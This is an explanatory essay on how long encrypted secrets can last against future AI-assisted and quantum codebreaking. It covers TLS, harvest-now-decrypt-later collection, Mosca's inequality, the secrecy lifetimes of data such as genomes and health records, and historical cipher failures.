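# Keeping secrets from future, more capable AI systems

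## What it takes for a secret to last

Long-term secrecy means keeping information from others for years or decades after its owner has encrypted it, removed the names from it or decided not to publish it. Attackers can keep attacking the same protection for as long as they like, and they may eventually have far more capable AI systems, quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary machines, or both. How much that matters depends on the secret lifetime, the number of years for which disclosure would still do harm. A company's quarterly results stop being sensitive when the company publishes them, while a person's genome stays sensitive for that person's lifetime and partly for their children's.

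Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. The key is a string of bits that the people communicating keep secret. The encryption method is normally public, so secrecy depends on the key. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, is fast enough for files of any size.

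Symmetric encryption requires both parties to hold the same key, but it does not give them a way to share it. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) addressed this problem as communication between computers was spreading. Until then, according to the paper, people sent the key ahead by private courier or registered mail. Couriers cannot serve a large network because each pair of people needs its own key. For any two people in a group of a million to talk in private, the group would need almost 500 billion keys.

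Public-key cryptography removes the need for a courier to deliver a secret key. Each party has a public key and a private key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie defines such a system as one that separates the ability to encrypt from the ability to decrypt. Many people can then encrypt messages that only one person can decrypt. The same separation makes digital signatures possible, because only the holder of the private key can produce the signature and anyone with the public key can check it.

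### One web connection

Suppose a medical researcher uploads a file to a hospital's web server. The file contains patients' records, with the names removed, and an unpublished result about a drug. The browser and the server protect the upload with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) describes the current version, in which the two machines first agree on a key and then use it to encrypt the file.

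The browser first sends a random number, a list of the symmetric ciphers it supports, and a key share, which is the public half of a key pair made for this one connection. The server replies with its own key share. Each side combines its private half with the other side's public half, and both get the same secret number.

In a toy version of the key exchange, the browser and the server both know the numbers 29 and 2. The browser picks a private number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2^5 on division by 29, which is 3. The server picks 11 and sends the remainder of 2^11, which is 18. The browser then raises 18 to the power 5, the server raises 3 to the power 11, and both get a remainder of 15, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 29, 2, 3 and 18 and has to find one of the private exponents. With numbers this small, anyone can do it by trying each possibility. With numbers more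 than 600 digits long, no published method does it in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

Both machines derive symmetric keys from the shared number and encrypt everything from then on. The server must also prove that it belongs to the hospital, because an impostor could have run the same exchange. It sends a certificate that ties the hospital's name to a long-term public key. It also signs the whole exchange with the matching private key. After a final check, the file travels under symmetric encryption in separately protected records.

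### What a security level means

Cryptographers measure protection by how much computation the best known attack requires. A security level of 128 bits means the attack takes about 2^128 operations. The best known attack against a well-designed symmetric cipher is to try every key, so each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

The machines on the Bitcoin network compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) puts their combined rate at nearly 1.1 × 10^21 hashes a second for late October 2026. The machines can do nothing else, so they could not search for keys, but their rate is a fair yardstick for the largest computations that anyone pays for. At one trial per hash, trying all 2^56 keys (about 7.2 × 10^16) of DES, the cipher that the US government adopted as a standard in 1977, would take 66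 millionths of a second. Trying 2^128 keys (about 3.4 × 10^38) would take 9.8 billion years. On average, a search finds the right key in half the time needed to try them all.

| Trials needed | At a billion a second | At 1.1 × 10^21 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^56 | 2.3 years | 66 millionths of a second |
| 2^80 | 38 million years | 18 minutes |
| 2^112 | 1.6 × 10^17 years | 150,000 years |
| 2^128 | 1.1 × 10^22 years | 9.8 billion years |

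Faster hardware alone does little against 128-bit security. An attacker with a thousand Bitcoin networks would still need almost ten million years. But a mathematical shortcut that cut the work from 2^128 to 2^80 operations would let a single Bitcoin network finish in 18 minutes. The security level therefore reflects the best attack that people know of, and a new discovery can lower it overnight.

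Key lengths differ so much between methods because known shortcuts weaken some more than others. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists the key sizes that give equal strength. AES provides 128 bits of security with a 128-bit key. RSA, a public-key method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs 3,072 bits because known factoring methods are far faster than trial and error. Elliptic-curve methods, which use the arithmetic of points on a curve, need 256.

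Barker and Barker also warn against trusting a single number. Advances in codebreaking and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on this practice, and a quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with relatively few resources. Protection is also only as strong as its weakest part. If the hospital's server agrees on a 256-bit AES key through a key exchange with 128 bits of strength, the researcher's file has only 128 bits of protection.

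All of this is computational security, which holds only because the best known attack needs more computation than anyone can perform. A recording of a TLS connection contains enough information to determine the key, just as 3 and 18 determine 15 in the toy exchange. LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* traces the reasoning to letters by the mathematician John Nash, who saw that a short stretch of ciphertext more or less determines the key, but that the system could still be safe in practice if finding the key took long enough. Information-theoretic security is stronger. It holds against unlimited computation because the attacker's data does not determine the secret, as with the one-time pad, whose random key is as long as the message and is used only once. The web relies on computational security because short, reusable keys are much easier to handle, but that security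 depends on a judgement, made on a particular date, that an attack would take long enough.

### Four ways to lose a secret

The contents of the researcher's file can get out in four ways. Someone who recorded the connection can break the stored ciphertext. Someone can steal the key or the device, or exploit faulty software. Someone can infer who the patients are, or what the file contains, from side data, which is other information that an attacker can match against a protected record. And another team can discover the drug result for itself. Encryption protects only against the first. It helps with a stolen laptop only if the thief doesn't have the key and so has to break the ciphertext.

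"Harvest now, decrypt later" means copying encrypted data today in order to read it once a way to break the encryption exists. The US National Security Agency states that adversaries are already doing this (NSA, 2026). It gives no figures and names no one, but it collects foreign communications itself and so is well placed to know. More capable AI adds to the risk by finding new mathematical attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two that its researchers found using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other targets a version of AES with fewer scrambling rounds than the full cipher. Neither affected any system in use, but they weaken the assumption, built into estimates of how long a cipher will last, that codebreaking advances at the pace of human specialists.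 That assumption looked weaker still on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Stealing a key is usually far easier than breaking a cipher. The strengths in the NIST draft assume that software generates keys at random and handles them by strict rules, but Barker and Barker concede that "these rules are often not followed". Software can also leak information about a key while using it correctly. Rescorla gives a simple example of a weak key, in which two machines derive their shared secret from a password and an attacker can try likely passwords instead of searching 2^128 possibilities.

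AI affects how long a secret lasts because it can find software flaws quickly. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an open letter from those two companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others, which warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of the signatories sell cloud services and AI models and benefit from urgency, but their argument is sound. AI lowers the cost of skilled intrusion, so targets that once didn't justify a week of an expert's time become worth attacking. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code, but a flaw that an attacker finds first exposes the plaintext immediately, however strong the cipher is.

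With some key-exchange modes in older versions of TLS, a thief who stole the server's long-term private key could decrypt recorded connections. Version 1.3 dropped those modes, and all its public-key exchanges have forward secrecy. The long-term key is used only for signing, so stealing it later does not reveal earlier traffic. Forward secrecy does not protect against someone who can break the key exchange itself, because the recording contains both key shares.

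Someone can infer a secret without having the key or breaking the encryption. An observer of the upload can see which machines are communicating, when, and roughly how much they send. TLS, as Rescorla states, "does not hide the length of the data it transmits", although either side can pad its messages to obscure it. If the hospital publishes files of known sizes, an observer can often guess which one a visitor downloaded. The patients' records carry a bigger risk, because the people who receive them lawfully see them in plaintext. A recipient may be able to match an age, a rare diagnosis and a date of admission to a local news story or social media post that names the patient. Finding out which person a nameless record belongs to is called deanonymization. The labour involved has often limited it, because a person has to read the record, think of places to look and compare what turns up,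 which is hardly worth doing for ten thousand strangers. An AI system that reads and compares text for pennies removes that limit, even if it is no cleverer than the person.

The drug result can also become known without anyone gaining access to the file. Other laboratories study the same disease with similar tools, and any of them could find the same result. Ralph Merkle, for example, arrived at the idea of public-key cryptography independently of Diffie and Hellman. The findings of December 2026 may be another case of independent discovery, since Anthropic and OpenAI say that they made them "separately", though they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AI systems that can carry out research speed up rediscovery for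 everyone with access to a comparable model. How long a laboratory can keep a result secret then depends partly on how soon someone else asks such a model the same question.

### Copies that have already left

Organisations that learn of a weak algorithm can replace it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes cryptographic agility as the ability to swap algorithms rapidly if AI uncovers a new mathematical shortcut. A swap protects the hospital's next upload but not a recording of the last one, because the recording contains the old key exchange and ciphertext and sits on a disk that the hospital does not control.

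Barker and Barker advise that once an encryption algorithm weakens, the owner of the data should treat as suspect any information that outsiders could ever have obtained in encrypted form. Re-encrypting the stored file with a stronger algorithm does not solve this, because an attacker can work on the earlier copy. Information encrypted with the weakened algorithm may still be confidential if the ciphertext never left the owner's control. Data therefore has to be encrypted strongly enough when it is sent to protect it for as long as it must stay secret.

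An owner can at least limit in advance how much each key protects. TLS 1.3 now forbids machines to reuse a key share between connections, so someone whose attack takes substantial resources has to repeat it for each recorded connection. That protects the bulk of an archive better than the one file an attacker wants most. The other ways of losing a secret are just as hard to reverse. A hospital can take a dataset off its website but cannot get back the copies people have downloaded, and no one can make a result secret again after a second team has published it.

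Signatures age differently, because some only have to be secure at the moment they are checked. A forger who breaks the signature algorithm ten years after the researcher's connection cannot go back and impersonate the server on that day. Barker and Barker note that an old signature on a stored document can remain valid if the owner adds a stronger one before the old algorithm weakens. Equipment with the signature check built in is harder to protect. NSA warns that the algorithms in firmware and in the hardware that verifies it may be difficult to update during a device's working life. A device that checks its updates with a broken algorithm would accept a forged update, and the owner may have no remedy except to replace the hardware.

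## Setting how long the secret must last and who may already hold a copy

The owner of a file usually cannot tell whether someone recorded it as it crossed the internet. The owner can still estimate how long the file must stay secret, how long switching to stronger encryption will take, and how soon a recording might become readable.

### From recording to reading

In a harvest-now, decrypt-later attack, the attacker intercepts encrypted traffic, stores it, waits for a way to break the key exchange, and then decrypts the recording. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, ran this sequence from capture to decryption on a test system, using the main protocols for web traffic and remote logins.

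To intercept traffic, the attacker needs access to the network, for example through a tap on a fibre cable, a cooperative internet provider or a presence in a data centre. A passive tap sets off no alarm and leaves no trace. The stored copy takes up about as much space as the traffic itself, because ciphertext looks random and does not compress. Once there is a way to break the key exchange, the attacker uses it to recover the shared number and, from that, the symmetric keys.

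No known quantum computer can yet recover that number, so Blanco-Romero and colleagues simulated one by modifying the software to log the private values that such a machine would find. With those values and the recordings, their programs decrypted the traffic in every protocol they tested. The experiment shows that little work remains once a quantum computer has recovered the values, but it does not indicate when that will be possible.

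An attacker who cannot store everything can choose which traffic to keep. A browser normally names the server it is contacting in its first message, unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can keep a hospital's traffic and discard video. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name, but this helps only when many sites share the same network address. The opening messages also reveal which key-exchange method the machines picked, so an attacker can discard connections that already use post-quantum cryptography, the public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers, and use all the storage for the rest.

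### Evidence that it happens

The NSA offered no evidence for its statement that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. The French, German and Dutch security agencies have named the practice as a threat scenario, which is a weaker claim. The publicly available documents mostly concern collection by the United States.

The Intercept's *XKEYSCORE* (2015) describes an NSA search system whose collection sites stored everything they captured. As of 2009, they kept content for three to five days and metadata (who communicated and when) for 30 to 45 days. These sites intercepted a very large volume of communications but were not building a permanent archive of them.

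Under *Title 50 War and National Defense*, the part of the US Code that covers intelligence, agencies may not keep certain communications to or from Americans for more than five years unless a message is "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". NSA rules that became public in 2013 contained a similar exception, which let the agency keep encrypted material for as long as it was useful for codebreaking. According to Princeton CITP's *Is the NSA keeping your encrypted traffic forever?*, those rules can be read narrowly, as letting an NSA researcher keep some ciphertext to learn how to break it, or broadly, as letting the agency keep any encrypted message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation favoured the broad reading.

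Just Security's *The Latest Rules on How Long NSA Can Keep Americans' Encrypted Data* argues that the NSA probably collects whole classes of encrypted traffic, or plans to, because it cannot search the body of an encrypted email for a target's address. This is an inference from how the legal text is worded. But Robert Litt, then general counsel to the US Director of National Intelligence, told an oversight board in 2014 that the programme in question was targeted and not bulk collection. An agency can also select encrypted traffic by the address of the machine that sends it.

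The documents prove mass interception and a legal power to keep ciphertext, but not that a large archive exists. There is precedent for reading intercepted messages long afterward, since American codebreakers in the Venona project read Soviet telegrams years after collecting them. An owner of long-lived secrets should plan as if a copy exists, even though there is probably no copy of an ordinary connection picked at random.

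### What decades of storage cost

Blanco-Romero and colleagues start from an estimate that the world's broadband users generate 8.8 billion terabytes of traffic a year. Storing 1% of that for a year at commercial cloud prices, $12.16 per terabyte, would cost about $1.1 billion. A state with its own tape library would spend about $460 million on tape for the same data. This is a one-time cost of $5.25 per terabyte, and the tape can last more than 50 years on a shelf. Neither figure includes the cost of interception, which varies too much between countries to model. In Russia, for instance, the law makes internet providers pay much of it.

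The paper estimates that storing all traffic would cost $107 billion a year and calls that affordable for the largest defence budgets, but this covers only one year's traffic. An attacker who kept old recordings while adding new ones would be paying more than a trillion dollars a year after ten years, assuming constant traffic and prices. A selective archive is much more plausible. Cost is no obstacle for a single target, since keeping a terabyte of one hospital's traffic for 25 years costs $304, even at the cloud price.

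### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that everyone must replace today's public-key methods before large quantum computers exist, and that systems needing long-term confidentiality must do so sooner still. How much sooner follows from an inequality now known by Mosca's name. Let x be the secret lifetime, y the time the owner needs to migrate to encryption that resists the break, and z the time until the break. Some data will be exposed if

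x + y > z.

Suppose an organisation needs 25 years of secrecy, will finish migrating in 2.5 years and will have its current encryption broken in 10. Then x + y is 27.5, well above z. A message it sends in December 2026 must stay secret until December 2051, but the break comes in December 2036, so anyone with a recording can read the message for the last 15 of those 25 years.

The last message sent under the old encryption is exposed for longer. It is sent in June 2029 and must stay secret until June 2054, but the break still comes in December 2036. The message is protected for 7.5 years and readable for the remaining 17.5 years, which equals x + y − z.

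| Date of the break | Message sent December 2026: years readable | Message sent June 2029: years readable |
|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 23 | 25 |
| December 2031 | 20 | 22.5 |
| December 2036 | 15 | 17.5 |
| December 2046 | 5 | 7.5 |
| December 2056 | 0 | 0 |

If the break comes before the migration ends, as in the first row, an attacker can read the last message as soon as it is sent. Migrating faster reduces the number of exposed messages and removes the worst cases. Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that the migration time y can exceed ten years for complex infrastructure. Governments can shorten it by decree, up to a point. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030.

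The inequality assumes that the new encryption will hold. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's advice because post-quantum algorithms are relatively new and much less studied, which could make them more vulnerable to codebreaking by AI.

### When the break is a discovery

Outsiders get some warning before a quantum computer can break today's public-key methods, because they can follow much of the engineering progress. The expert surveys that Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite put the arrival of such a machine between 2030 and 2040. That forecast may be badly wrong, but forecasters can at least measure progress towards the machine.

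A mathematical discovery may break a cipher without new hardware, and the finder may tell nobody. For example, according to Schneier's *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities*, the NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. The technique broke a variety of ciphers then thought secure, but academic cryptographers learned of it only in the early 1990s.

This kind of secrecy affects both z and y. The true z is the date when the first attacker can read the traffic, but the owner sees only the date when the public finds out. An owner who waits for an announcement before starting to migrate also adds the whole period of secrecy to y. If someone privately broke a key exchange in 2030 and the news came out in 2045, that owner would send readable messages for those 15 years and then until the migration was finished.

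Outsiders know few details of the weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government in late 2026. Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and notes that NIST has issued one statement, which names no algorithms. Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only alongside a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mentioned none. On this view, connections without post-quantum protection "might be retroactively compromised much sooner than anticipated".

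Officials said the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests the attack may be barely practical, so few organisations can afford to run it until someone improves it. If so, z, the time until a break, is shorter for a secret that interests a wealthy state than for one that interests only a criminal gang. Because a single date is too unreliable to plan on, an owner would do better to run the calculation twice, assuming a break in 10 years and then in two, and see which data changes category.

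### What forward secrecy changes

Forward secrecy protects recorded connections from someone who steals the server's long-term key, but it only adds work for someone who can break the key exchange. In the old TLS mode that encrypts each connection's secret with the server's long-term RSA key, an attacker who breaks that key can read every recorded connection that used it. With forward secrecy, the attacker has to break each connection separately. Blanco-Romero and colleagues expect a quantum computer to need hours to days per key for a common elliptic curve. Even at one hour each, 10,000 recorded connections would take one machine almost 14 months.

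How much that helps depends on how much computation each break takes. If a mathematical shortcut let an ordinary computer break one connection in a few seconds, it could break 10,000 in less than a day.

Some TLS 1.3 data lacks even this protection. To save time, a returning browser can send data immediately under a secret left over from an earlier connection, and an attacker who breaks the earlier exchange can read that data too. Administrators can switch this feature off, which adds a short delay. SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, can force an attacker to break more exchanges than TLS does because it can run a fresh key exchange in the middle of a connection. In one of the paper's tests, a five-megabyte transfer used 37 separate exchanges and grew by only about 2%. But an attacker who wants only the password sent at the start still has to break just one exchange.

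### Why signatures run on a different clock

A connection's signature only has to hold when it is checked, so an attacker gains nothing by recording it today. The calculation for signatures therefore leaves out the secret's lifetime, and an owner who replaces them before the break is safe. In the worked case, migration takes 2.5 years and the break comes in 10, so there is no exposure. If the break came in one year, forgers would have a year and a half to impersonate servers and read whatever people sent them.

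That is why Valsorda says that post-quantum authentication has gone from "a later thing to a now thing". Many organisations sensibly upgraded key exchange first, because recording traffic in advance threatens only confidentiality. With a nearer z, they can no longer put off upgrading authentication. Signatures are also harder to replace gradually. Each connection that switches to a stronger key exchange is better protected from that moment, but a server with a new certificate can still be impersonated as long as its visitors' browsers also trust the old kind.

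### How long different secrets must last

Data can stay sensitive long after its owner has stopped using it. The table's ranges for health records and audits, and its lower figure for state secrets, come from Blanco-Romero and colleagues. The upper figure for state secrets comes from the cryptographer Steven Bellovin. The other rows are rougher estimates, based on what would end the harm from disclosure. The last column gives the exposure of the last message sent before migration, assuming that migration takes 2.5 years and the encryption is broken in 10 years.

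| Data | Years of secrecy | What ends the harm | Years readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 to 5 | The card expires | 0 |
| AI model weights | 1 to 5 | Anyone can get a comparable model | 0 |
| Financial audits | More than 7 | Legal and commercial interest fades | 0 up to 7.5 years of secrecy |
| Health records | 25 to 50 | The patient dies, or the condition no longer matters | 17.5 to 42.5 |
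| State secrets | 25 to 75 or more | The people and methods involved are gone | 17.5 to 67.5 or more |
| A confidential source's identity | 50 to 80 | The source and close relatives die | 42.5 to 72.5 |
| Genetic records | 80 to 100 or more | The person and their children die | 72.5 to 92.5 or more |

How long model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, must stay secret is the least certain. Their commercial value fades as rivals catch up, but weights can also retain pieces of the training data, so a model trained on patients' records may need protection for as long as the records do. The same applies to any file that mixes short-lived and long-lived secrets. The drug result in the researcher's upload stops being secret on publication, but the patients' records in it must stay secret for decades, so the whole file needs protection for decades.

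### Whose threat model

Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubts that most people need to worry about keeping secrets for decades. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) notes that the agency was addressing the operators of national security systems. The agency fears an adversary who records conversations now and decrypts them in a few decades, and it wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. "Their threat model is probably not your threat model!" Bellovin writes, giving the example of an Amazon purchase history, which hardly needs protecting for 75 years.

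This is right for most traffic. Few people send anything that a foreign intelligence service would pay to store, and most of what they send soon loses its value. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar distinction in a statement that Otto quotes. He urged organisations with sensitive data to move faster and recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

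The argument is weaker for a purchase history if the break comes in two years instead of several decades. Orders can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a religion, and the buyer will probably still be alive and employed when someone reads them. The argument fails outright for records that could harm someone for a lifetime if exposed. If a hospital uploads a newborn's genome in December 2026 and the child lives to 80, the genome must stay secret until 2106, five years longer than a state secret with a 75-year life. If the encryption is broken in 2036, anyone who recorded the upload could read the genome for 70 of those years. The family may be as unlike the NSA as Bellovin's typical reader is, but the hospital has to plan on the NSA's timescale for that file, even if protecting its appointment reminders can wait.

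## Estimating how long a cipher will hold

A hospital that has to protect a genome until 2106 needs to estimate z, the time until a break, but nobody has proved that breaking AES, RSA or any other practical cipher must take a long time. Cryptographers assume that certain problems are hard because capable people have tried for decades to solve them quickly and failed. A proof that public-key encryption can be secure would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

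These hardness assumptions have to hold in nearly every case. Half of all numbers are even, which makes a factor trivial to find, so RSA software multiplies two large primes. The assumption is that almost every number made this way is hard to factor.

### What a security reduction proves

A security reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attack on a cipher into a solution of some well-studied problem. If the problem is hard, the attack cannot exist. In 1979 Michael Rabin gave a reduction for a close relative of RSA, showing that anyone who can decrypt its messages can also factor the public key. RSA itself has no such proof. Factoring the key breaks RSA, but there may be a way to decrypt without factoring. The toy key exchange has the same gap. An eavesdropper who finds the private exponent 5 or 11 can compute the shared secret, 15, but nobody has shown in general that getting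 the secret is as hard as finding an exponent.

Reductions can also lose some of the problem's strength. Suppose a problem takes 2^128 operations, and the reduction needs 2^40 times as much work as the attack it starts from. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88 operations, which a machine working at the Bitcoin network's rate would finish in a little over three days. The cipher may be much stronger, but the proof doesn't show it. A reduction also covers only the kind of attacker it describes. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed how to recover private keys by timing the computer that used them, an attack the proofs of the day didn't cover.

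Some reductions start from a problem that computer scientists consider hard in general. The 3-SAT puzzle has a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The solver has to find a setting that satisfies every rule or show that none exists. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists an AI-found reduction from 3-SAT to the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a lattice (a regular grid in many dimensions) nearest to a given target. The reduction shows that even an approximate answer, within a factor of n^(1/400) in n dimensions, is hard to find. In 1,000 dimensions that factor is about 1.017, so the theorem covers points up to 1.7% further from the target than the nearest one. Lattice encryption needs much cruder approximations to be hard too,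 and for random lattices as well as the worst ones.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Since proofs stop short of the question, the remaining evidence is how earlier estimates turned out.

| Case | Forecast or claim | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129, 1977 | 40 quadrillion years to factor a 125-digit number | Volunteers factored a 129-digit number in 1994 | Better algorithms, then hardware |
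| DES, 1977 | A $20 million machine could try every key in a day | A machine costing under $250,000 found a key in 56 hours in 1998 | Hardware |
| LCS35, 1999 | 35 years of computing | Solved in 2019 after about 3.5 years of computing | Faster chips and software |
| Rainbow, 2005 | Smallest version about as hard to break as 128-bit AES | A laptop recovered a key in 53 hours on average in 2022 | A new mathematical idea |
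| SIKE, 2011 | Smallest version about as hard to break as 128-bit AES | One processor core recovered a key in about an hour in 2022 | A new mathematical idea |
| Chen's lattice algorithm, 2024 | A quantum computer could solve certain lattice problems quickly | Withdrawn after eight days | An error in the proof |

RSA-129 was a challenge that Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* with a $100 prize. The forecast came from Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, and was wrong by a factor of trillions. Faster computers alone cannot explain the error, because the forecast also assumed a much worse algorithm. The 1978 journal paper on RSA by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman included a formula for a faster factoring method. For a number the size of RSA-129, it gives about 19,000 years at a million steps a second. That was roughly right, since the volunteers of 1994 used the equivalent of about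 5,000 years at a million instructions a second, spread over some 1,600 computers.

In their DES forecast, Diffie and Hellman warned that the key was too short. They were right, though the government kept the standard for another two decades. The cipher's mathematical design held up better than its key. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found a shortcut, but it needed 2^43 blocks of plaintext with their ciphertext, or about 70 terabytes of each, so searching all the keys remained the more practical attack.

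Rivest built LCS35 as a time capsule. Opening it takes about 80 trillion squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Rivest allowed for progress and expected chips to reach 10 gigahertz by 2012. They never did, but chips did more work per clock cycle and the software improved. Nobody found a mathematical shortcut, yet Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished about 15 years early on an ordinary desktop, and a team with specialised hardware was about to finish after two months of computing.

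SIKE, a key-exchange method, and Rainbow, a signature scheme, were both candidates in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards. NIST advanced SIKE to a further round on 5 July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted their attack on 30 July. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before SIKE's underlying method existed. The attack relied on extra points that SIKE's users had to publish along with their keys. It did not solve the more general problem that had made people trust SIKE, which is still unsolved. Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow that February, which let an attacker forge signatures but exposed no encrypted data, whereas a recorded SIKE exchange would now be readable.

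Yilei Chen's April 2024 paper alarmed cryptographers because most of the new standards were based on lattices. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found the same flaw in one step of the proof, and Chen acknowledged that he could not fix it. Even a correct proof would not have covered the versions in the standards, so an owner who abandoned lattice encryption that week would have done so unnecessarily.

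Many designs have held. The best published attack on the full 128-bit version of AES, designed in 1998 as Rijndael, is only about four times faster than trying every key. An improved attack in 2008 broke the original key sizes of Robert McEliece's 1978 public-key system, but the system survives with larger keys. RSA has also survived by using larger numbers. Recht (2026) points out in *Cryptopocalypse* that people still use RSA 32 years after Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could break it. Four days after Recht wrote this, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in unnamed algorithms, so one of these designs may already have failed.

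These cases are a hand-picked sample, so the proportion of failures among them means little, but the way each design failed is more useful. Hardware progress took two decades to defeat DES, and anyone could follow it. Breaking the smallest version of SIKE was estimated to take 2^128 operations, but a new idea made it possible in an hour, less than a month after a standards body had judged SIKE worth further study. SIKE's larger versions were broken too. An owner can allow for better hardware by using a longer key, but that may do nothing against a new idea.

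### A hypothesis that fell without exposing any data

A theoretical result can be correct without making any encrypted file less safe. One example concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. A 3-SAT puzzle with n on/off switches has 2^n possible settings. Researchers had found methods that need only about 2^(0.39n) steps, and they kept lowering the 0.39. The hypothesis is that this lowering has a limit, so that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

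OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. One of Anthropic's internal research models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In both refutations, the exponent of the running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

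Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, which rules out an error like Chen's. But Lean cannot check whether the statement being proved is the intended one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked this for OpenAI's proof and found that it states the intended result correctly, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

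The refutation concerns asymptotic running time, which is how the number of steps grows as the input gets larger without limit. An attacker cares about the number of steps for an input of a particular size, and a method that is faster asymptotically can be far slower at that size. Suppose a new method takes 2^(1000√n) steps, while trying every setting takes 2^n. The new method is faster only when n is above a million. With 128 switches, it would take about 2^11,314 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every setting.

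The real gap is much wider. Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The algorithm in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) switches, a number with about three billion digits. A version in an appendix lowers the threshold to 2^131,071, which has 39,457 digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. So on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, either version tries every setting.

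The search for an AES key can be written as a 3-SAT problem with well under a million variables, which is too few for OpenAI's algorithm to help a codebreaker. AES also has fixed key sizes, so a statement about how solving time grows as problems get larger without limit cannot determine its security level. The algorithm does damage theory, because researchers had proved that many problems cannot be solved faster if the hypothesis holds, and those results have lost their support.

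Better versions of OpenAI's algorithm may follow. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first draft completely unreadable and that he and Paturi joined a group led by Ryan Williams of MIT to make sense of it. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an elementary 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass developed within a month, with extensive help from ChatGPT. Szeider's thresholds apply only to OpenAI's algorithm, though any successor would have to improve on them enormously before it threatened anyone's data. The quantum attack on structured lattices that Anthropic published in November 2026 is also impractical for now, but Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, warns that "constants can be and very often are improved!"

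### From a yearly risk to a 25-year secret

A cipher could be broken in any year, but its owner can use a guess about the yearly risk to estimate the odds that it will last. Suppose, for illustration, that a cipher has a 3% chance of being broken each year, given that it has lasted until then. It survives one year with probability 0.97, two years with probability 0.97 × 0.97, and 25 years with probability 0.97^25, or about 47%. Even this small yearly risk makes the cipher slightly more likely than not to be broken within 25 years.

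| Yearly chance of a break | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years | Survives 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 96% | 90% | 73% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 45% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% | 9% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.02% |

To have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for 25 years, its owner needs a cipher whose risk of being broken is about 0.4% a year. The historical record is too short to identify one. AES has lasted 28 years since its publication, but a cipher with a 10% yearly risk would last that long about one time in twenty. Its survival is good evidence against risks above 10%, but it does little to distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.3% risk. Pooling several old ciphers would give more years of data, but people tend to choose the ones that survived. Confidence in AES rests more on what cryptographers have learned from attacking it, including how little their best attacks improve on brute force, than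 on its age.

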